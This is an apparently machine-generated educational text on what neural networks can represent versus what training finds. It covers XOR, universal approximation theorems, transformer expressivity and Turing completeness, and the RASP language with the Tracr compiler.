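# What neural networks can represent and what training finds

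## What is the difference between representing a function and learning it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A network can represent a given function, such as adding two numbers, if some choice of weights would make it compute that function. It can learn the function if training, the automatic procedure that sets the weights from examples, would produce such weights. Researchers call the first property expressivity (or representability) and the second trainability (or learnability). People have written down working weights for some tasks that the same kind of network fails to learn from examples.

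By 1969, someone who knew the target function could design the weights of a small multi-layer network by hand, but nobody had a broadly effective method for finding such weights automatically. According to the textbook chapter *Breaking Through*, the lack of such a method was central to the period's scepticism about neural networks.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A simple network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias (which also counts as a weight below), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and a layer's width is the number of hidden units in it.

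Once the architecture (the layers, widths and connections) is fixed, only the weights remain to be chosen. If a network has nine weights, each choice of weights is a point θ in nine-dimensional space. The set of all such points is the parameter space, Θ, and f_θ is the function the network computes at θ. Different points can give the same function, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but not f_θ.

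Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the correct ones on the training examples. The loss is typically something like the average squared difference. Its gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Each step depends only on the slope at the current point, so the end point depends on where training started. Practitioners normally draw the starting weights at random, usually as small values centred on zero, which is called random initialisation.

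### The parts of a transformer

Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A table turns each token into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Every later layer reads the vectors at all positions and adds to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

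Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the vector at position i by three weight matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ (Bhattamishra, 2026, *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*). The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how relevant position j is to position i. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive proportions that sum to one. For example, if there are two positions with scores of 0 and ln 3, the proportions are ¼ and ¾. The head's output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. In a language model, position i can attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

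The feed-forward layer is a small network of the kind described above. It acts on each position separately, using the same weights for every position, and adds its result to the residual stream. Transformers also rescale the vectors between these steps (layer normalisation), and a last linear map turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

### Two statements with different quantifiers

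For Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, expressivity concerns the functions for which suitable parameter settings exist, and learnability concerns whether training can reach those settings. Spelled out for a target function f, the two statements are:

- **Expressivity:** there exists a θ in Θ such that, for every input x, f_θ(x) = f(x).
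- **Trainability:** given a stated training procedure, a source of training data and a distribution of starting weights, the procedure returns weights that compute f with probability at least p, at a cost of at most c.

The resources used in training may be measured in examples, training steps or computing time, and theorists often require only an error below some small ε, rather than exact computation of f. The expressivity statement doesn't involve data, a starting point or a procedure, so one set of working weights proves it, wherever those weights came from. The trainability statement is about the particular weights the procedure returns. Its probability p is taken over the random start and the random data, so exhibiting a good θ proves nothing about p.

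In the trainability statement, the procedure must be fixed without knowledge of the answer. Otherwise a program that ignores its data and prints hand-written weights would count as learning f with probability 1. Learning theory avoids this by requiring one algorithm to work for a class of targets. In the standard model, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an efficient learner must handle every target in the class and every distribution of examples. It must return a function with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a polynomial number of examples and polynomial time. Experiments on neural networks usually run much narrower tests, often with one optimiser on one target. A failure in such a test may go away with a different optimiser or a different distribution of starting weights.

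### XOR, by hand and from zero

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to compute it:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This shows that the architecture can represent the function. It has nine parameters: two incoming weights and a bias for each of the two hidden units, two output weights (here 1 and −2), and an output bias (here 0).

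Now we start all nine weights at zero and train on the four rows with average squared error. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to the value of its hidden unit, which is zero on every input. The gradient for each weight or bias feeding into a hidden unit has that unit's output weight as a factor, which is also zero. So eight of the nine weights never move. The ninth, the output bias c, has gradient 2c − 1, and gradient descent moves it from 0 towards ½. At c = ½, the network outputs ½ for every input, the loss is 0.25, and all nine gradients are zero, so more training changes nothing.

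Starting all weights at zero is the extreme case of a more general problem, which the DeepLearning.AI lecture *random initialization* calls symmetry breaking. Hidden units that start with identical weights get identical updates, so they keep computing the same function throughout training. Two identical units are equivalent to one unit with a larger output weight, and one ReLU unit cannot compute XOR. Its output can only rise, or only fall, as the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b grows. To compute XOR, the sums at (0,1) and (1,0) would have to both be larger, or both be smaller, than the sums at (0,0) and (1,1). This is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total.

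### Three sources of error

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a trained network into three parts. The risk of a function is its average loss over the whole distribution of inputs, rather than over the training examples.

- **Approximation error** is the gap between the lowest risk that any weights in Θ achieve and the lowest risk that any function at all achieves.
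- **Estimation error** (the survey's "statistical error") is the largest difference between risk and training loss, over all the functions the network can compute. It arises because the training set is only a sample.
- **Optimisation error** is the gap between the training loss that the procedure reached and the lowest training loss that any weights achieve.

A trained network's risk exceeds the best possible risk by at most the approximation error, plus twice the estimation error, plus the optimisation error. The estimation error counts twice because it bounds the gap between risk and training loss for both the trained network and the ideal one it is compared with.

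Expressivity results bound only the approximation error. Universal approximation theorems, for instance, show that large enough networks can come arbitrarily close to any function in a broad class. In the XOR example, the approximation error is zero because the hand-written weights compute XOR exactly. If all four inputs are equally likely, the estimation error is also zero because the training set matches the distribution exactly. The network that started from zero still has an excess risk of 0.25, all of it optimisation error.

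Much of the theory leaves out this last term. Of the three approaches that Jiao and colleagues compare, two assume that the optimisation error is zero, meaning that training has found the best weights for the data. The third analyses the training algorithm, but only for a special architecture (many small networks side by side, with their outputs added in adjustable proportions) and a version of gradient descent that keeps the weights within set bounds. Training can miss the best weights because the loss is generally not a simple bowl-shaped function of them, so reaching a point where the gradient is zero does not guarantee a low loss. The network stuck at ½ is an example.

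### What random starts and extra units change

Random initialisation makes the hidden units different from one another, so training can change them in different ways. For a two-unit network, success still depends a lot on luck. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 such networks on XOR for ten million steps, each from its own random start. Only 296 got the loss below their very strict threshold of 10⁻¹².

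Those 296 fell into six groups. One group of 34 networks matches the textbook formula above once the inputs and outputs are rescaled. Another 83 networks computed a rescaled |x₁ − x₂|, which agrees with the textbook formula on all four inputs but not in between. At (½, ½), for example, the textbook formula gives 1 and |x₁ − x₂| gives 0. In this set-up, about 3% of runs produced the weights a person would probably write down.

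Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, proved why small networks fail so often on a simplified version of the problem. Their inputs are ±1, the units have no biases, and the output weights stay fixed at +1 for half of the hidden units and −1 for the other half. Two units of each kind are enough to compute the function. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both require a positive output, but any hidden unit that is active on one of them outputs zero on the other, because its two weighted sums have opposite signs. One positive unit must therefore start out active on each of these inputs, which happens half the time. The two negative units must meet the same condition on the other pair of inputs. Both conditions hold in a quarter of random starts, so gradient descent ends with at least one wrong output with probability at least 0.75. With more than 16 units of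 each kind, it reaches a global minimum within about thirty steps with probability above 99%.

Extra units also help when the output weights are free to move. The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) tabulate an XOR experiment by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, with 1,000 runs at each width:

| Hidden units | Runs that learned XOR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% |
| 4 | 78.3% |
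| 6 | 92.5% |
| 8 | 96.8% |
| 10 | 98.5% |

The two-unit figure is higher than in the experiment by Theiss and colleagues, but the optimiser, the starting distribution and the measure of success all differ. Frankle and Carbin also took ten-unit networks, removed hidden units during training until two were left, and reset those two to their original random weights. These two-unit networks succeeded 83.3% of the time. They had the same architecture and task as in the 49.1% case, but their starting weights had a different distribution.

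Extra units also make a good random start more likely on other small problems. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) studies a noisy relative of XOR, where a good start has hidden units pointing into all four quadrants of the plane. Ten random units are more likely than four to cover all the quadrants. In *When Both Layers Learn* (2026), the target is a linear function, and a two-unit ReLU network gets stuck only if both output weights start with the same sign, which happens in half of all starts. With ten units, the chance that all the signs agree is 1 in 512.

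Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*. Once a network is wide enough, the probability of starting within a given distance of a global minimum grows with width. Part of the reason is that a wider network has more ways to compute the same function. In the XOR formula, for example, one could duplicate the second hidden unit and split its output weight of −2 into any two weights that sum to −2, such as −1.5 and −0.5, without changing any output. Two hidden units can already represent XOR exactly, so the extra units only improve the odds that training finds a solution.

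### Which way the inference runs

If a network cannot represent f, then for every θ in Θ, f_θ gives the wrong output on some input. Training can only return weights in Θ, so no optimiser, data set or amount of computing power will help. As Bhattamishra puts it, "a model cannot learn what it cannot represent". This limit depends on the network's architecture and size. For example, one ReLU unit cannot learn XOR because it cannot represent it, but two units can represent it.

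Proving that a network can represent a function f does not show that training will find it. Training may still fail because the examples do not determine f, or because the search for good weights is computationally too hard. The standard example is parity (whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones), which transformers can represent but, as Kövér and colleagues note, fail to learn in practice. A training run that ends with the correct function does prove that the function is representable, because the run produces weights that compute it. But the 704 failed runs on XOR were no evidence that two units are too few.

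Expressivity results can still be a useful guide to training when they include the size of the network needed. In experiments with transformers and recurrent networks (which read a sequence one element at a time), Bhattamishra found that architectures generally perform better after training on the tasks they can represent more easily. Relying on this tendency can be badly misleading, as parity shows.

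The distinction matters for claims about which goals an AI could have. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This is a claim about what is possible, so one can support it without mentioning training. To claim that training is likely to produce an AI with a particular goal, one has to specify the training procedure, the source of the data and how probable that outcome is.

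## What do universal approximation theorems prove?

Universal approximation theorems cover a whole class of functions, whereas one set of working weights, as in the XOR example, proves only that a network can represent one function. The classical versions guarantee that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every error tolerance, some network with a single hidden layer approximates the function to within that tolerance across the region. The best-known versions appeared in 1989, and later work extended them to transformers.

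### The theorem and its conditions

Take a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of N units and one output:

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here σ is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) allowed σ to be any continuous function that tends to 1 as its input goes to +∞ and to 0 as its input goes to −∞. He proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube [0,1]ᵈ and every ε > 0, some N and some choice of weights give |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube.

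In the theorem, N can depend on f and ε, and there is no limit on N or on the size of the weights. The theorem doesn't give one network size that works for every function.

The target has to be continuous because G is continuous, and a continuous function that approximates a jump must be wrong by about half the jump somewhere near it. For classification, where the target jumps at the boundary between classes, Cybenko proved a weaker guarantee that the error is small everywhere except on a set of arbitrarily small volume. The domain has to be bounded because each unit flattens out far from the origin. With one input, any such network approaches a constant as x grows, so it can't approximate a sine wave over the whole real line.

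Cybenko's proof works by contradiction. Suppose these networks could not come close to some continuous function. Then the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result in functional analysis, would give a way to assign positive and negative weights to regions of the cube, not all zero, so that every possible hidden unit averages to exactly zero. Cybenko showed that no such assignment exists. The proof shows that a good network exists, but it doesn't give the network's weights or a value for N.

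Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar theorem for any closed and bounded domain. Their theorem requires that σ never decrease but allows it to jump, so it covers hard on/off thresholds. They also showed that a network with n hidden units can fit any n data points exactly.

A few years later, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, worked out which activation functions suffice. Under mild conditions on σ's discontinuities, the theorem holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding hidden units doesn't raise the degree of the network's output. If σ(z) = z², for example, every hidden unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic. ReLU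 isn't a polynomial, so it qualifies. The biases matter too. With σ = sin and no biases, every function of one input that the network can compute satisfies G(−x) = −G(x), so it can't approximate a cosine on [−1, 1].

### A proof for one input

For ReLU units and a single input, one can prove the theorem by construction. Let f be continuous on [0, 1].

1. Cut the interval into N equal pieces of width h = 1/N, with end points x₀ = 0, x₁, …, x_N = 1.
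2. Join the points (xⱼ, f(xⱼ)) with straight lines. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is uniformly continuous, so for small enough h it changes by less than ε within any piece. The straight line on that piece stays between the two end values, and f is within ε of both, so the line is within ε of f.
3. Write the broken line as a network. If sⱼ is the slope of the j-th piece, then

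G(x) = f(0) + s₁ReLU(x) + (s₂ − s₁)ReLU(x − x₁) + … + (s_N − s_{N−1})ReLU(x − x_{N−1})

Each unit outputs zero until x reaches its bend point, then adds the required change of slope. A broken line with N pieces therefore needs N hidden units. Step 2 needs the interval to include both end points. For example, the function 1/x is continuous on 0 < x ≤ 1, but it rises without limit near zero, so no broken line with finitely many pieces stays close to it over the whole interval.

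For a smooth function, we can calculate how many pieces we need. The gap between a curve and a straight line joining two of its points is at most Mh²/8, where h is the horizontal distance between the points and M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For f(x) = sin(2πx), M = 4π², so the gap is at most π²h²/2. Keeping this bound below 0.01 requires h ≤ 0.0450, so we need 23 equal pieces, which give a bound of 0.0093. With only 22, the broken line falls 0.0102 below the top of the wave.

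The resulting network has 23 hidden units. It begins

G(x) = 6.205 ReLU(x) − 0.460 ReLU(x − 1/23) − 0.886 ReLU(x − 2/23) − …

and the coefficient at the bend point j/23 is −1.706 sin(2πj/23). The error shrinks with the square of the number of pieces, so an error of 0.0001 takes 223 units. Every weight came from a formula for the target.

### How the size grows with the number of inputs

The same idea extends to d inputs if we cut the unit cube into small cells and store one value of f for each. The construction is simple with two hidden layers. For each input, a few ReLU units make a function tᵢ that equals 1 inside the cell's range and falls to 0 just outside it. Then ReLU(t₁ + … + t_d − (d − 1)) equals 1 inside the cell and 0 when any input is well outside its range. Multiplying this by the cell's stored value and summing over all the cells approximates f, except in thin margins between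 the cells.

The number of cells becomes unmanageable as the number of inputs grows. With 23 intervals per input, there are 529 cells for two inputs, 12,167 for three and about 41 trillion for ten. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which would give more than 10¹⁰⁶⁷ cells.

Leshno and colleagues avoid the second hidden layer by reducing the problem to functions of one input. Sums of one-variable functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, can approximate any continuous function of many variables. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², and a broken line can approximate each square because it is a function of one number. This proves the theorem for one hidden layer, but a complicated target may need an enormous number of weighted sums.

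Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a class of functions for which the required size need not explode. A Fourier transform writes f as a combination of waves, with an amplitude f̂(ω) for each frequency vector ω. Barron measured how much a function oscillates by

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

which is large when fast waves have large amplitudes. If C is finite, then for every N some network with N sigmoidal units has an average squared error of at most (2rC)²/N on a ball of radius r. The dimension d doesn't appear in the exponent. If rC = 5, for instance, a million units guarantee a typical error of 0.01, whether there are three inputs or three hundred.

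The reason is the same as for opinion polls, whose accuracy depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the population. Barron showed that f is an average over infinitely many hidden units. If we draw N of them at random from the right distribution, the squared error of their average shrinks like 1/N.

This works because the units adapt to the target. Barron also proved that if one fixes N functions in advance and adjusts only how much of each to use, the squared error can't shrink faster than N^(−2/d) across the whole class. With ten inputs, cutting the squared error to a tenth at that rate takes 100,000 times as many functions, compared with ten times as many units under Barron's bound for networks.

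C can itself grow exponentially with d, which makes the bound useless in high dimensions, although Barron lists many functions for which C grows only like √d or d. The upper bound can also be very loose. For the sine wave above, it guarantees a typical error of 0.01 only with about 395,000 units, while the broken line needs 23.

Other theorems use depth in place of width. As *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) recounts, Hanin and Sellke proved that a network with d inputs needs hidden layers only d + 1 units wide if the number of layers is unlimited.

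### Transformers as universal approximators

A transformer applies the same weights at every position and moves information between positions only through attention, so it wasn't obvious that the classical theorems would carry over. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a version for sequences of fixed length whose tokens are vectors of fixed size. For any continuous function between such sequences on a closed and bounded domain, and any ε > 0, some transformer has an average error below ε. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units in the feed-forward part, but the number of layers has no limit, and the proof leaves out layer normalisation.

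In the construction, feed-forward layers first round the input to a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give each token a number that identifies the whole sequence it appears in, so that "I" in "I am happy" and "I" in "I am Bob" get different numbers. Finally, more feed-forward layers act as a lookup table from these numbers to the desired outputs.

The lookup table accounts for almost all of the network's size. The grid has (1/δ)^(dn) points, and the number of layers grows in proportion to n times that. For ten tokens of two numbers each and a spacing of 0.1, there are 10²⁰ grid points. Yun and colleagues argue that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because a function that is only assumed to be continuous can take unrelated values in different cells, and the network has to store all of them. So the theorem shows what transformers can do by memorising an answer for every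 cell, and no practical model is large enough to do that.

### Transformers as general-purpose computers

Researchers have separately studied which algorithms a transformer can carry out on inputs of any length. The usual standard is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape, which it reads and writes one cell at a time. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine, and hence run any algorithm. As Yun and colleagues point out, universal approximation and Turing completeness don't imply each other, since the first concerns continuous functions and the second strings of symbols.

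Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, showed how to build a transformer that imitates any given Turing machine. Their network follows the original transformer design, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder produces outputs one at a time, each time looking back at what it has already produced. Every output records one step of the machine: its state and the symbol it is reading. To produce the next record, the decoder

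- applies the machine's rule table, using a feed-forward network, to get the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move;
- adds up all the moves so far, using attention, to find the machine's new position on the tape;
- attends to the most recent step at which the machine was in that position, and copies the symbol it wrote there.

The list of past outputs serves as the tape. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough to simulate a machine with q states and s symbols, using vectors of 2q + 4s + 11 numbers. For ten states and three symbols, that is 43 numbers.

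The proof relies on assumptions that real models don't meet. The network's numbers are fractions with unlimited precision, attention selects the highest-scoring positions instead of averaging by softmax, and the decoder may run for as many steps as the machine does. Precision matters because the network must represent every position differently, however long the run. With fixed precision there are only finitely many position vectors, so adding them has the same effect as using a larger alphabet. Pérez and colleagues showed that a transformer without position information responds only to the proportions of the different symbols in its input, so their fixed-precision transformer isn't Turing complete.

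In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) proved that, for any fixed limits on running time and memory, a transformer encoder can imitate any program that stays within them. The number of layers grows in proportion to the time limit, and the context window (the number of tokens the network handles at once) grows in proportion to the memory limit. Their construction stores the program in extra tokens placed before the input, and the network's other weights act as an interpreter. They produced those weights with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The result covers functions that assign fractional scores to a finite set of possible answers, as a classifier does. In their experiment on an algorithmic task, standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find the compact solution that the researchers had built by hand.

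### Data, search and behaviour outside the domain

Apart from size, the theorems leave three matters open that training has to deal with.

One is data. The broken-line construction used exact values of the sine at chosen points, whereas a learner gets whatever examples are available, often with noise. Since a network with n hidden units can fit any n points exactly, a perfect fit alone reveals little about the values between them. For functions in Barron's class, the error after fitting N units to m examples is at most a constant times C²/N + (Nd/m) log m. Adding units shrinks the first term and raises the second, so the best number of units depends on the amount of data. Barron put it at about C√(m/(d log m)) in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*.

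This bound still assumes that the weights fit the examples about as well as possible. Barron proved that choosing the units one at a time keeps the 1/N rate, which makes the search for weights easier, but he knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for the class in polynomial time. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning". Other early papers were less precise about the difference between representing a function and learning it. For example, the abstract of Hornik (1991) describes continuous mappings that "can be learned", although the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White had earlier listed "inadequate learning" among the possible reasons for a network's failure in practice, along with too few hidden units and a target that the inputs don't determine.

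The theorems also give no guarantee outside the chosen domain. The 23-unit sine network is accurate to 0.01 on [0, 1]. It has no bends to the right of 1, so its output continues in a straight line with slope 6.2. At x = 1.25 it outputs 1.55, where the sine is 1, and at x = 2 it outputs 6.2, where the sine is 0. To the left of 0, all its units are off, so it outputs 0.

Adding another unit, c·ReLU(x − 1), leaves the output on [0, 1] unchanged for any value of c. Beyond 1, c = −6.2 makes the curve roughly flat and c = 100 makes it rise steeply. With more units that bend beyond 1, the network can approximate any continuous curve that starts from the same value at x = 1. So two networks can agree exactly on the whole domain and differ almost arbitrarily beyond it. If all the training examples lie in [0, 1], c·ReLU(x − 1) is zero on every one of them, so the gradient with respect to c is also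 zero and gradient descent leaves c at its initial value.

### When a deep network can represent a function but gradient descent cannot learn it

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves one formal link between approximation and training. Roughly, if a deep network can learn a function by gradient descent, then a shallow network can approximate that function at least slightly better than a trivial guess.

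Their targets take the values +1 and −1, and they use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), where y is the correct value and ŷ is the network's output. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of exactly 1. The theorem is about a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, … of increasing difficulty. A type of network weakly approximates the sequence if there is a polynomial p such that, for every k, some network of that type has a loss on f_k of at most 1 − 1/p(k). This is a weak requirement, since the advantage over always outputting 0 may shrink towards zero as k grows, as long as it stays at least 1/p(k).

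Malach and colleagues proved that if networks with two hidden layers can't meet this standard, even when their width grows faster than any polynomial in k, then gradient descent on a deeper network barely improves on its starting loss. This holds if the deeper network has polynomially many weights and training runs for polynomially many steps from a standard random initialisation.

The proof bounds the gradient near the starting point. While the outputs stay between −1 and 1, the gradient for a weight θᵢ is, apart from its sign, the average over all inputs x of f_k(x) · ∂g/∂θᵢ, where ∂g/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the network's output on x changes with θᵢ. At a standard initialisation, this rate varies only gradually with x, so a shallow network can approximate it. If the rate were noticeably correlated with f_k, the shallow network would be too, but by assumption no shallow network is. Every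 component of the gradient is therefore tiny, so the weights hardly move, and the same argument applies after each step.

Their main example is a function studied by Telgarsky, which alternates between +1 and −1 across 2ᵏ thin stripes. A deep network can represent it with few units. The function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function k times in a row gives a zigzag with 2ᵏ straight pieces, and the stripes are +1 or −1 depending on whether the zigzag is above ½. For k = 20, the zigzag takes 20 hidden layers of two units each, or 40 units in all. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag needs more than a million units. As k grows, shallow networks of reasonable size do almost no better than chance on the stripes, and by the theorem, gradient descent on the deep network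 doesn't learn them either.

The theorem applies only to gradient descent with the exact gradient over all possible inputs, and the number of inputs d stays fixed while k grows. The shallow networks can have width exponential in d. The smoothness condition on the starting point holds for differentiable activation functions but not for ReLU, though Malach and colleagues expect the proof to extend to it. They did not prove the result for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method in practice, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Abbe and Sandon had already shown that, with one example per step and a suitable network, stochastic gradient descent can imitate any polynomial-time PAC learner. Proving that it fails on some task would therefore be as hard as proving that no efficient learner exists for that task.

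The theorem is also consistent with depth being helpful. Some functions used to separate shallow networks from deeper ones seem to pass the weak test, because a shallow network can roughly approximate them. Malach and colleagues leave open whether deeper networks can learn those functions accurately.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee that training succeeds. Malach and colleagues also studied statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Such an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions to slightly better than chance if and only if linear combinations of one fixed list of polynomially many features can weakly approximate every function in the class. Parities over an unknown subset of the input bits do not meet this requirement, although a network with one hidden layer of polynomial width can compute every such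 parity exactly.

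## How is a transformer written by hand?

The transformer in Yun and colleagues' proof is enormous because it stores an answer for every cell of a grid. A transformer that carries out a short algorithm can be far smaller, but someone has to work out what each attention head and feed-forward layer should do. Researchers now do this with programming languages whose operations match the parts of a transformer, and with compilers that turn the programs into weights.

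### The RASP language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced the first of these languages, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works on sequences with one entry per input position. It starts with two of them, the tokens and their positions (called indices). For the input "hello", these are [h, e, l, l, o] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. The program builds new sequences from them with three main kinds of operation:

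- **Elementwise operations** apply the same function at every position separately. For example, indices + 1 gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. These correspond to feed-forward layers.
- **Select** compares two sequences and returns a table of true and false entries (a selector). Row i of the table marks the positions that position i should read from. This corresponds to the attention pattern.
- **Aggregate** takes a selector and a sequence, and averages the entries that each row marks. If a row marks the entries 10 and 20, the output at that position is 15. This corresponds to an attention head's weighted average of values.

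Another operation, selector_width, counts the marks in each row. If each position of "hello" selects all positions with the same letter, the widths are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], which is how often each letter occurs.

RASP is restricted so that a transformer can run any program written in it. Information moves between positions only through select and aggregate, and whether position i reads from position j can depend only on the values at those two positions. RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

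A RASP program therefore gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads that a task needs. For example, Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether two kinds of brackets are each balanced. It needs two layers and three heads in total, the same as a network that Bhattamishra and others designed by hand in 2020. This limit doesn't cover the width of the feed-forward layers. RASP allows practically any elementwise function, and Weiss and colleagues justify this with the universal approximation theorem of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, which puts no limit on width.

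### A program traced on five tokens

The following program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = indicator(tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Take the input x, a, c, x, x. The first line is an elementwise operation that gives is_x = [1, 0, 0, 1, 1]. In the second line, each position selects itself and everything before it. Attention averages over the selected positions, so each row of the attention matrix divides a total weight of 1 equally among them:

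| Reading position | x | a | c | x | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (a) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 (c) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 (x) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 (x) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

The third line multiplies each row by is_x and adds up the products. The last row gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 3/5. The matrix is the same for every five-token input because the selector compares only positions.

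### How Tracr turns the program into weights

RASP describes what a transformer should do but doesn't produce one. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied a compiler that does, in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program, with an arrow from each operation to those that use its result.
2. List the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance.
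3. Translate each operation separately into a feed-forward block or an attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers.
5. Give every variable its own part of the residual stream and stack the blocks.
6. Write out the weight matrices, merging blocks that run in parallel.

The compiled frac_prevs network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including one dimension for each possible token and one for each position. The dimension for the current token contains a 1 and the dimensions for the other tokens contain 0, which is called a one-hot encoding. The last two hold the numbers is_x and frac_prevs. No two variables share a dimension, so a layer can read one without interference from the rest.

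**Feed-forward layers.** To compute is_x, a single hidden unit can read the dimension for the token "x" and write the result to the is_x dimension. A function of several one-hot variables becomes a lookup table, with a hidden unit for each combination of values. With two variables, if a and b are the dimensions for one value of each, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both values occur and 0 otherwise. The unit's output weights write the table's entry for that combination. For numerical inputs, Tracr uses piecewise linear approximations, like the broken line that approximated the sine wave.

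**Attention heads.** Multiplying the query matrix by the transpose of the key matrix gives one matrix that determines all the scores. With one-hot positions, the score between positions i and j is one entry of that matrix, so the compiler can copy the selector into it, with a large number λ where the selector is true and 0 where it is false. Softmax then divides nearly all the weight equally among the selected positions. With λ = 10, for example, position 1 in the table above would give itself a weight of 0.9998 instead of 1, and a larger λ would bring it closer to 1. As the head averages, its value and output matrices copy is_x into the frac_prevs dimension.

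Softmax proportions always sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. Tracr therefore requires a special token at the start of every input, which a head can attend to when the selector marks no other position.

**Layers.** Each block has to come after the blocks whose results it uses, and attention and feed-forward layers have to alternate. The frac_prevs program needs a feed-forward layer followed by an attention layer. Tracr's networks start with an attention layer and end with a feed-forward layer, so the compiled network has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing. Tracr assigns blocks to layers by rules of thumb, which always give a correct network but sometimes a deeper one than necessary.

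Longer programs chain more of these blocks. To sort a list of different numbers, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer count how many numbers are smaller than each number. For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are their positions in the sorted list, starting from 0. A second attention layer then moves each number to its position. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, though they had to rewrite some because Tracr doesn't support every RASP feature.

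### Compressing a compiled network

Giving every variable its own dimensions is wasteful, and trained networks appear not to do it. They seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that aren't at right angles, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others whose directions overlap with it. This does the least harm when those features rarely occur together.

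Lindner and colleagues tested whether gradient descent would produce superposition in a compiled network. They added a matrix W that compresses the residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number d. Every layer writes through W and reads through its transpose. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only W, with a loss that penalised differences from the original network in the final output and in each layer's output.

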